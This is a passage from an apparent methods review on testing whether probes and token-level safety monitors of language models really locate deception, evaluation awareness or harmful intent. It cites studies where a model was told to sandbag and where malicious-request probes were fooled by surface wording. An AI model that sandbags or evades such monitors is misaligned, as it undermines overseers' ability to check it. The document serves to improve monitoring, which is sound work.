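These baselines are useful and easy to run, and more probe papers should include them. They make it unlikely that length or special characters alone explain the probe's performance. But they can't establish Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the probe has learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

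The random directions are a weak baseline. Their average AUROC will be near 0.5 even if some of them separate the prompts well, because a random direction is about as likely as its opposite, and if one has an AUROC of 0.7, the other has 0.3. The share of random directions that reach 0.816 would be more informative. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the probe's layer from 80 by its AUROC on the same data set, so each random direction should also be scored at its best layer. The probe would probably still score higher, but by a smaller margin.

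Other surface features could still explain the probe's results. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it misclassified real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. A stronger baseline would be a classifier trained only on word counts and formatting, or the same probe procedure applied to a randomly initialized network. Without such a baseline, the finding that the probe classified 94.2% of prompts from one deception data set as tests is hard to interpret, because the model may represent them as tests or the probe may be responding to their format.

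The study also shows why experiments on latents need unrelated latents as controls. The researchers told the model to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then amplified individual latents to see whether accuracy would recover. The best latent restored 25% of the lost accuracy. A latent for Japanese emoticons, which has no obvious connection with tests or deception, restored 21.8%. If the researchers had tried only latents with relevant labels, the 25% would have looked like evidence that the labels were right.

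### Shuffling the colours

Nguyen and colleagues also display individual prompts with test-like tokens in red and deployment-like tokens in blue. None of the baselines apply to those colours. Shuffling the token scores within each prompt would scramble the heat maps, but each prompt's average would stay the same, and so would the AUROC and every comparison in the table.

The part-of-speech probes have a label for each word, so their accuracy depends on getting individual tokens right. Most safety probes, however, have only sequence-level labels. Beating a random baseline can then show that the activations contain more information about the property than the baseline captures, but not which tokens that information comes from.

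The location test for saliency maps also works for probes if people have independently marked the relevant tokens, but the analyst has to retrain the probe on each random copy of the network. The activations of random networks still carry word identity, so their heat maps will also highlight words that are common in the positive examples, such as "surgery" in a set of invented excuses. If the trained network's heat map matches the marks no better than the random networks' heat maps do, a list of suspicious words might have located the lies just as well.

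## Retraining, planted signals and interventions

A random baseline shows how high a score can get without the property, but not what produced a particular hot spot. To find out, the analyst can change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the hot spot changes too. The suspected cause may be the training run, the position of a passage, the labels, the wording or the activations.

### Retraining with one thing changed

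Suppose a deception probe gives its highest scores to the words about the grandmother's surgery. The analyst retrains the probe in several ways and compares the old and new score maps on the same texts.

| What changes | If the hot spot disappears | If it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | It depended on the starting weights | Anything the runs share could still explain it |
| Sample of texts | A few training texts produced it | Wording common to all the data could explain it |
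| Loss or aggregation rule | The old rule helped to shape it | The labels or the activations could explain it |
| Layer | The information may exist only at some layers | Word identity and position, which most layers carry, could explain it |

Two measures are useful for the comparison because they can disagree completely. Take a map of 100 tokens, and let the five highest-scoring tokens swap ranks with the next five. The rank correlation between the old and new maps is 0.998, but their top fives have no token in common. The overlap of peaks therefore needs its own number. The usual one is the Jaccard index,

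$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are, for example, the top 25% of tokens in each map. Two random sets of that size have an index of about 0.14.

Agreement across seeds is weak evidence that a hot spot is in the right place. All the runs share the labels, loss, architecture and usually the data, so they also share any artifact that these produce. For some probes, agreement is guaranteed. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has only one best solution, and a difference of means involves no randomness, so every seed gives the same map. In *SpanUQ* (2026), five seeds of a probe for uncertain passages had nearly the same AUROC (standard deviation at most 0.017). This is good evidence that the probe's accuracy isn't luck, but it is little help in telling whether the scores reflect uncertainty or something that accompanies it.

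Disagreement is more informative. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of text classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers on top of a pretrained encoder. The two classifiers gave the same answer for the vast majority of texts. The researchers compared the first classifier's saliency maps with those of the second, and with those of a classifier whose top layers were untrained. The table shows the average Jaccard index over four encoders and four data sets.

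| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

SHAP estimates a token's influence by hiding many combinations of tokens. The gradient maps' agreement index of 0.68 is far above 0.14, but an untrained classifier agrees just as well, so the agreement can't come from what the top layers learned. Some of it may still be legitimate, because the "untrained" classifiers kept their pretrained encoders. Binder and colleagues made the same argument about randomizing only the upper layers of an image classifier.

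Coarser maps are more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens, and in one comparison two trained classifiers had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of the texts. When one of the classifiers was untrained, sentence maps usually overlapped less than token maps, so having fewer units to choose from doesn't fully explain the greater stability. Stability also depends on the method used to make the map. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models with different seeds and found that maps based on how information mixes between tokens agreed better than gradient maps, by both rank correlation and overlap.

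Any result needs a null to compare it with. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), for example, uses a tool that explains a model's output scores by groups of related tokens. A new training run recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens that two earlier runs had agreed on. A nearest-neighbour method recovered 43% to 49% of them, and groups from unrelated comparisons recovered only 1% to 2%. The new run's result is therefore far above chance, but the nearest-neighbour method, which requires no training, recovered more than half as many tokens.

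### Sparse autoencoders that learn different latents

Sparse autoencoders are much less repeatable than linear probes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

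By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. A larger pair trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, but an L1 penalty also caused the false chat-only latents described earlier, so latents that recur across runs can still be artifacts.

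Some of the unshared latents have convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might conclude that the model has no such feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing unstable latents hurt the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents because they fired less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The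 word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

But together the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Suppose one run has three perpendicular directions that span a three-dimensional region, and another has a direction that mixes the three equally. Its similarity to each of them is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so it fails the 0.7 threshold even though the region is the same. A heat map of one such latent would change with the seed, but a map of the whole group's contribution might not.

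The amount of training data also affects how many latents reappear after retraining. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. In one setup on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 50 million tokens and only modestly worse at 5 million. The 29% may be closer to the maximum than it looks, since Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% to 42% of latents matched between runs with identical data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a particular latent will reappear, so a claim about one latent needs a separate check that it does.

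A shared seed can also make autoencoders agree. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They think an earlier finding, that latents match across neighbouring layers, probably depends on the shared seed.

### Planting a signal at a known place

Retraining shows whether a hot spot is stable, but an analyst who plants the signal also knows where the hot spot should be. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does this for saliency maps by planting a shortcut in the training data:

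1. Add examples with an inserted token that determines the label.
2. Train one model on the original data and another on the mixed data, and check that they do equally well on ordinary text.
3. Test the second model on texts where only the shortcut predicts the label. High accuracy confirms that the model relies on it.
4. See whether the saliency method ranks the inserted token at the top.

Without the third step, a low rank for the token could mean either that the method failed or that the model never learned the shortcut.

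Planting passages in the input is simpler for an existing monitor. In a test of long-context recall, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase at one of five relative positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through text from old books. To adapt this design, the analyst inserts a dangerous instruction between two sentences of a harmless text, runs the model again and records where the highest score falls. Repeating this with the same instruction at different positions shows whether the peak moves with the instruction or stays in place, as a peak caused by position would.

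The analyst then inserts neutral passages of the same length and style as a control, because any insertion interrupts the text and a probe may respond to that alone. Suppose the text has 600 tokens, the passage has 30, and a peak counts as a hit if it falls within the passage or up to 15 tokens after it. A peak at a random position would be a hit 7.5% of the time. If the dangerous passages get 16 hits in 20 texts and the neutral ones get 5, the right baseline is the neutral passages' 25%, not 7.5%.

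Planted passages have two limitations. They contain trigger words, so a probe that responds only to "explosive" passes the test. The model also reads an inserted lie rather than generating it, so a deception probe meant to detect the model's intent hasn't failed if it doesn't respond to the passage.

Researchers can also plant a signal in the activations without changing the text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds a concept's vector at one of ten labelled tokens, asks the model which one was affected, and compares the result with a clean run of the same prompt. It also shuffles the labels so that the model can't succeed by favouring one letter. The same approach works for a probe only if the vector is added at a layer earlier than the one the probe reads, because adding $c\,w$ to the activation it reads raises its score at that token by $c\lVert w\rVert^2$,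 whatever the probe has learned.

### Labels for individual spans

Researchers can also label locations that occur naturally instead of creating known ones. The most developed example for language models is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Models wrote long, detailed answers, then Claude Sonnet 4 picked out names, dates, citations and similar items and checked each one by web search. An item counted as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or couldn't confirm it.

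The probe's loss starts with a term for every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each span. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong, so "born" shouldn't need a high score. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on general factual questions (LongFact) and on medical questions that were not in the training data (HealthBench). Recall is the share of hallucinated items caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

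| Method | LongFact AUROC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUROC | HealthBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.712 | 30% | 0.647 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.604 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.873 | 65% |
| Probe with trained adapters | 0.905 | 72% | 0.906 | 71% |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled continuations differ. The adapters are small additions to the model's weights, so they can change what the model writes as well as improve detection.

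Unlike the scores of most safety probes, these results give evidence about location, because the test compares true and false items, often from the same answer. But each item's score is the maximum over its tokens, so the test doesn't check which token in a name is wrong. It also doesn't count high scores on words outside the labelled items, which a reader of the heat map would still see.

The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process detected 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If 200 of 1,000 items are false, those rates give about 161 correct flags and 126 wrong ones, so 44% of the flagged items would be true. An analyst who treats such labels as ground truth should have people recheck a sample, especially where the probe and the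 labels disagree.

Some errors can't be located in a single token. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even though the academy and the year both exist, so the labelling process marks the whole phrase. The median span is five tokens, but a tenth are 13 or longer.

Span labels take a lot of work to produce because every item needs a search, but easier substitutes make probes less accurate. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers. But AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when probes were applied to other models' text instead of their own model's, so one labelled data set can serve several models.

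Span labels can't show which property the probe detects. The 70B model's linear probe also separated right from wrong answers to maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.864, despite having no training on maths. It may have learned something broader than fabrication, such as the model's uncertainty. That would be useful, but red would then indicate uncertainty rather than an invented name.

### Why plausible highlights are a poor standard

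When there are no span labels, people often check a heat map by judging whether the highlighted words make sense. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* shows that a few sensible examples prove little. Its probe predicts the relation between two entities, such as "child" or "crosses", from the outputs of attention heads just before the model writes the second entity. Because the probe is linear and each head's output is a sum over earlier tokens, the probe's evidence can be divided exactly among those tokens.

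The high scores for "crosses" mentioned earlier are ambiguous. The probe may have picked up the relation's meaning, since "crosses the river" describes it, or it may rely on words that typically appear with the relation, such as "Bridge".

To find out which was more common, the researchers scored how typical each word was of each relation and compared those scores with the probe's over many texts. The average rank correlation ranged from only 0.095 to 0.115 across the four models. About half the positive evidence fell on typical words, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the words counted as typical. Only 5% to 8% of the probe's errors closely followed the typical words. The researchers conclude that typical words are not the main driver.

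That is reasonable, though the lists of typical words came from only five examples per relation, and noise in the lists would also lower the correlation. Either way, a reader who had seen "Bridge" and decided that the probe was just matching words would probably have been wrong, and the picture would not have revealed the mistake. The scores also explain only the probe's decision, not how the model recalls the relation.

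### Deleting and replacing tokens

If a model's answer depends on the words a saliency map highlights, changing those words should affect the answer more than changing others. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested this by keeping the top 20% of tokens, removing the rest, and comparing the result with 50 random sets of the same size.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words keep (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the effect. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. But if words from other reviews fill the gaps, the score is 0.61, the two words keep only 39% of the effect, and the win rate drops to 68%.

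Across seven models and four tasks, switching between deletion and replacement sometimes changed whether the highlighted tokens beat random ones. For one Llama model on a reasoning task, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, where 50% is chance. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate. In 18 of 56 combinations, the highlighted tokens did worse than random ones under deletion, mostly because gradient maps favoured words like "a" at the start of a sentence. The win rates also did not detectably correlate with how well the highlights matched words that people had marked as important. A highlight that looks convincing is therefore no evidence that the model depends on the highlighted tokens.

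These random sets match the highlighted one only in size. Many words in a sentence carry little meaning, so a set of adjectives can easily outperform them. A stricter control replaces each name with another name and each phrase with another phrase of the same length.

The main objection to deletion is that it creates text unlike anything the model has seen, so part of any change in the output is due to the damage. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this problem at length. Comparing with random deletions helps because they do similar damage, but it helps only partly if removing a verb does more damage than removing an adverb. Another remedy, used in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), is to erase only part of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's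 score. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) instead fine-tunes the model on texts with random gaps until gaps are normal input. This works, but the fine-tuned model is no longer the one that someone wanted to explain.

Redundant evidence causes the opposite problem. If a review praises the acting in three places, deleting one of them may not change the model's output, as in the earlier network where either of two nodes could produce the output alone. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also be why two equally good classifiers highlight different words. Keeping only the highlighted words, as Basu and Chakraborty did, avoids this problem because the model will still give the same answer if those words are sufficient on their own.

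If a monitor scores a text by its maximum token score, deleting the highest-scoring token will nearly always lower the text's score more than deleting a random one, even if the monitor is a probe with random weights. The analyst therefore has to measure something other than the monitor's own score, such as the model's answer or a fact-checker's verdict on the edited text.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two natural texts that differ in one respect, so no sentence has to be corrupted. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test probes that detect malicious requests. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified at least 98% of the original examples correctly, but they labelled 63% to 92% of the harmless versions malicious. When GPT-4o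 rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes were therefore responding largely to the phrasing of requests in the malicious data sets.

The reverse test keeps the alarming word but makes the question harmless, as in "How to kill a Python process". The probes' false positive rate on such questions was 40% to 80%. The probes used only the last token of each prompt, and their harmless training examples came from very different data sets, so better-matched training data might have produced better probes.

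Pairs can introduce their own shortcuts. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) matched a harmful and a harmless request to each of 198 photographs, so that the photograph alone could not reveal the answer. A probe on the photograph and text together reached an AUROC of 0.939, but a probe given the text with a blank grey image reached 0.965. Removing every pair with an obviously dangerous word didn't fix the problem. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a word-count classifier solved a safety test as well as a probe did. Its replacement test keeps the requested action the same and changes whether the user has permission. Running a word-count classifier on the pairs before using them takes minutes and would catch many of these problems.

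For heat maps, the most useful pairs put the same phrase after two different contexts, as Bajwa and Poesio did with the statement about Pluto. Pairs that begin with the same text and differ later can be used to check the software. Activations don't depend on later text, so the scores before the first changed word must be the same in both versions.

### Removing the direction at the marked tokens

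The most direct intervention leaves the text alone and removes the probe's direction from the activations at the marked tokens:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \frac{w \cdot h_t}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

Removing the probe's direction at the marked tokens makes the probe's own score there constant by construction, so the test again has to measure what the model does next. It needs two controls: removing the same direction at random tokens, and removing other directions at the marked tokens. The activation differences that Minder and colleagues used are suitable directions for the second control.

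In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect hallucinations, but steering the activations failed to correct them in all seven models tested.

A small effect is hard to interpret, because other parts of the model often seem to compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified the attention heads that let GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right person's name. Switching them all off at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads supplied the name instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same compensation between whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across several models, though it was incomplete and noisy.

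*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this apparent repair is the loss of opposition that was already there. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the model's preference for "true", and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. The total is 6. Removing the first neuron also removes the second neuron's subtraction of 4, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10, and the second neuron appears to have compensated for the loss. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components responded proportionally to the main neurons, and 52 of those 68 opposed them. The researchers had picked the components for their connection to words about truth, so these fractions may differ elsewhere.

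They also show that setting a neuron to zero is a different intervention for different neurons. If a neuron's value is 4 for a true statement and 0 for the matching false one, zero is the value for "false". If the values are 5 and 3, zero is far below the value for "false", and the model may never produce that activation by itself. Replacing the value at the marked tokens with the one from the other half of a minimal pair avoids this problem. Trying a few values between the two shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at the extreme.

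## Checking a token-level monitor from start to finish

If a monitor only blocks exchanges or sends them to a person, its developers can judge it by how many harmful exchanges it misses and how many harmless ones it flags, without knowing which tokens scored high. Kramár and colleagues judged their Gemini probes this way. On very long prompts, one probe based on maximum scores caught every attack but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts, while a linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of attacks. Sending the roughly 8% of prompts where the chosen probe was uncertain to a larger model reduced errors further. The larger model reads the whole prompt, so it doesn't need to know which tokens scored high either.

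### When the location matters

The location of highlights matters once people read them, because highlights change what readers do. In *QE4PE* (2025), translators corrected machine translations with highlights on words that were probably wrong. To test whether the highlights identified errors or merely attracted edits, the study also highlighted random words at a matching rate. Translators into Italian made more edits when they saw highlights, but the highlighted places often contained problems they would have fixed anyway. Translators into Dutch made about as many edits with or without highlights, but concentrated them on the highlighted words. A reviewer's agreement with a highlight is therefore weak evidence that the highlight is correct.

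*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar risk when people checked facts with an AI assistant. Some forms of help raised accuracy most when the assistant was right and lowered it most when the assistant was wrong. Showing only the evidence, alongside search results, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's judgement was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. For a deception monitor, this suggests showing reviewers the source that contradicts a claim, perhaps instead of a colour. However, in *HoT* (2025), people checked a model's answers about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted in colour.

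The colour scale can mislead too. Bajwa and Poesio standardize the displayed scores by their spread within each response, so a response with tiny differences between tokens gets colours as strong as one with large differences.

Location also matters when a single spike can trigger a flag, especially if the system stops responses partway through, as in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025). Error rates on whole exchanges can hide flags set off by innocent words, so He and colleagues also tested 448 harmless prompts that put 64 alarming biology terms into crossword clues, translations, typo corrections and similar requests. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main test sets. Their own probe, designed to resist isolated spikes, beat the earlier one by only 1.5 AUROC points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen.

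A heat map needs the most testing when someone cites it as evidence about the model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) shows token scores for a prompt about employment scams. The high scores tend to fall on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords, which the paper takes as a sign that the probe can find the relevant passages. That may be right, but matching tokens against a list of scam words would produce much the same heat map. Safety documents now include evidence from activations too. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "white-box analyses of model internals".

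### Is the testing worth the effort?

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends choosing a proxy task, which is an objective test that tracks the real goal, and trying the easiest methods first. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how well these reconstructed activations. They now think they would have learned faster from proxy tasks. By the same reasoning, if a monitor catches misuse with few false alarms, its developers should spend their time on better training data rather than on proving where the signal is.

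*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a method that pushes a model's activations away from toxic language. A small classifier, trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, sets the strength of the push at each token. The researchers checked the classifier's scores against 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic comments, the AUROC for separating marked tokens from the rest was between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the model. The researchers call this "preferential rather than exact localization" and argue that the method doesn't need exact localization, because they had already measured how much toxicity it removes and how much ability the model keeps. This is a good argument for steering, but it wouldn't justify using the scores to show moderators which words to delete. For that purpose, a list of swear words would be a more relevant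 baseline than chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that explanations should be useful, but argues that a benchmark without a null or an uncertainty estimate "can still return dead salmons". For example, Wang and colleagues tested probes for malicious requests. The probes looked very useful on data like their training data, but a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate there too. On other collections of malicious requests, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5%.

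The two positions are closer than they seem, because the DeepMind team also warns about overfitting to a proxy task. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A sensible compromise is to match the testing to the use. A monitor that only blocks exchanges needs a simple baseline and test data from new sources. Anyone who displays or cites locations should also test them, which can take less than a day once the annotations exist.

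### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company runs a deception probe on a model that answers questions about documents. The company trained the probe on one label per response, and reviewers see its token scores as highlights. Before looking at any heat maps, the audit team writes down the hypothesis that, in flagged responses, the highest-scoring token falls inside the false claim more often than token position alone would explain. The team excludes the first token and the template tokens. Annotators who can't see the scores then mark the false claim in each of 200 flagged responses.

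| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe's peak is inside the marked span | 62% (124 responses) |
| Tokens inside marked spans | 25% |
| Peak is inside the span after the team swaps spans between responses at matched positions | 41% on average; p = 0.001 with 999 surrogates |
| Keyword baseline's peak is inside the span | 55% (110 responses) |
| Only the probe hits, or only the keyword baseline | 34 and 20 responses; p ≈ 0.08 |
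| Two seeds put the peak on the same token | 85% |
| Two loss functions put the peak on the same token | 45% |

The probe hits the span 62% of the time, compared with about 25% for a token picked at random. Swapped spans reach 41%, perhaps because peaks and false claims both tend to come late in a response. Position therefore explains 16 of the 37 points above chance, and the effect to report is the remaining 21. None of the 999 surrogates reached 62%. Running more of them might lower the p-value but wouldn't make the effect larger.

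The keyword baseline is a word-count classifier trained on the same responses as the probe, and its peak is the word with the highest weight. Both methods hit in 90 responses and both miss in 56, so only the other 54 can show which is better. If they were equally good, each of those 54 would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=34}^{54}\binom{54}{k}\frac{1}{2^{54}} \approx 0.08 .$$

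This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 14 points. If the true gap is 7 points, the team would need about 430 responses for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even if the probe clearly outperformed keywords, that wouldn't show that it detects an intention to deceive, because text can reveal deception without any particular word. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

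The seeds agree, so random variation in training has a fairly small effect on the peaks. Changing the loss has a much larger effect. It moves the peak in 110 responses, even though the texts, labels and activations are the same. The peaks match in the other 90, so at least 34 of the probe's 124 hits are in responses where the probe trained with the other loss peaks on a different token. That probe may still hit just as often, since two different tokens can lie in the same span. The team should run the swap test on it as well. If its hit rate is also about 62%, colouring whole sentences would be easier to defend than colouring single tokens.

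All of these hit rates depend on the annotations. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people highlighted the words supporting an explanation. Their highlights had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.89 with each other, but only 0.66 and 0.71 with the data set's original highlights. Careless annotators are a bigger problem. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of the spans that annotators had marked as errors in summaries, and slightly over half contained no error. Automatic labels have their own biases. *From Judgment to Interference* labels content words in harmful responses as harmful and leaves out function words, so a probe could score well partly by distinguishing content words from function words. In the audit, a second annotator should independently mark at least 50 of the responses.

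The strongest sentence that the results allow is something like this:

In 200 flagged responses, the probe's highest-scoring token fell inside the marked false claim 62% of the time, compared with 41% for spans swapped at matched positions (p = 0.001). But a keyword baseline reached 55%, and changing the loss moved the probe's highest-scoring token in more than half of the responses.

They don't support these two:

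- "The probe locates lies better than a keyword list does." The probe did better in this sample, but the difference could be chance.
- "The red tokens are where the model represents its intention to deceive." The annotators marked false claims, not intentions, and nobody tested what the model does with the activations at those tokens.

The company can reasonably keep the highlights as a rough guide. But in 76 of the 200 responses the reddest token is outside the false claim, so reviewers still have to read the whole response.

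### Which tests to run first

Annotation will often be the most expensive part, and most location tests need it. After that, a sensible order is from cheap to expensive:

1. Use the saved scores. Average them by position, swap spans between responses, and compare the peaks with a keyword baseline. This takes minutes and doesn't require running the model.
2. Run new texts through the model. Minimal pairs, planted passages and harmless prompts with alarming words each need one forward pass, meaning a single run of the model over the text.
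3. Retrain the probe with other seeds, losses and samples of the training data. This can be quicker than the previous step if the activations are already on disk. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds. But training on very long prompts cost them 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.
4. Randomize the language model's weights. Every random copy needs its own activations and its own probe.
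5. Retrain the language model, for example to plant a behaviour at known places. Few audits need this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several useful nulls need no more than one forward pass, and that bootstrapping can reuse saved activations. Running the tests that need the least compute first also lets a team stop early. If swapped spans had reached 60% in the audit, there would have been little reason to retrain anything to defend the highlights.

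### When the results disagree

Different tests often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things.

| One result | Another result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor separates harmful from harmless exchanges | Its peaks match the marked spans no better than swapped spans | It detects the property without locating it | Keep the monitor and remove the highlights |
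| Peaks beat swapped spans | A keyword baseline does about as well | The peaks may follow wording | Put the same words in harmless sentences |
| Seeds agree | Losses disagree | The loss chooses among several plausible tokens | Repeat the swap test for each loss |
| The probe finds planted passages | It misses natural ones | The planted passages contain obvious trigger words | Plant passages without those words |
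| Peaks fall inside the spans | Changing the activations there doesn't change the model's answer | The model doesn't use the information, or also has it elsewhere | Claim only that the information is present |
| Peaks match one annotator's spans | They don't match another's | The annotators define the property differently | Agree on a definition and mark the texts again |

### What to report

A short statement is enough if it covers six things. For the invented audit, it would include:

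- Claim: the peak falls inside the false claim more often than position explains, in responses that this monitor flagged. The audit doesn't cover responses that the monitor missed.
- Null: spans swapped between responses at matched positions.
- What the null keeps: each response's scores, and the usual positions of peaks and false claims. It doesn't keep the link between a false claim and its wording, which is why the audit also needs a keyword baseline.
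- Number of surrogates: 999.
- Effect over the null: 21 percentage points, with the keyword result next to it.
- Training choices varied: the seed and the loss. The team didn't vary the layer or the training texts, so the peaks might depend on those too.
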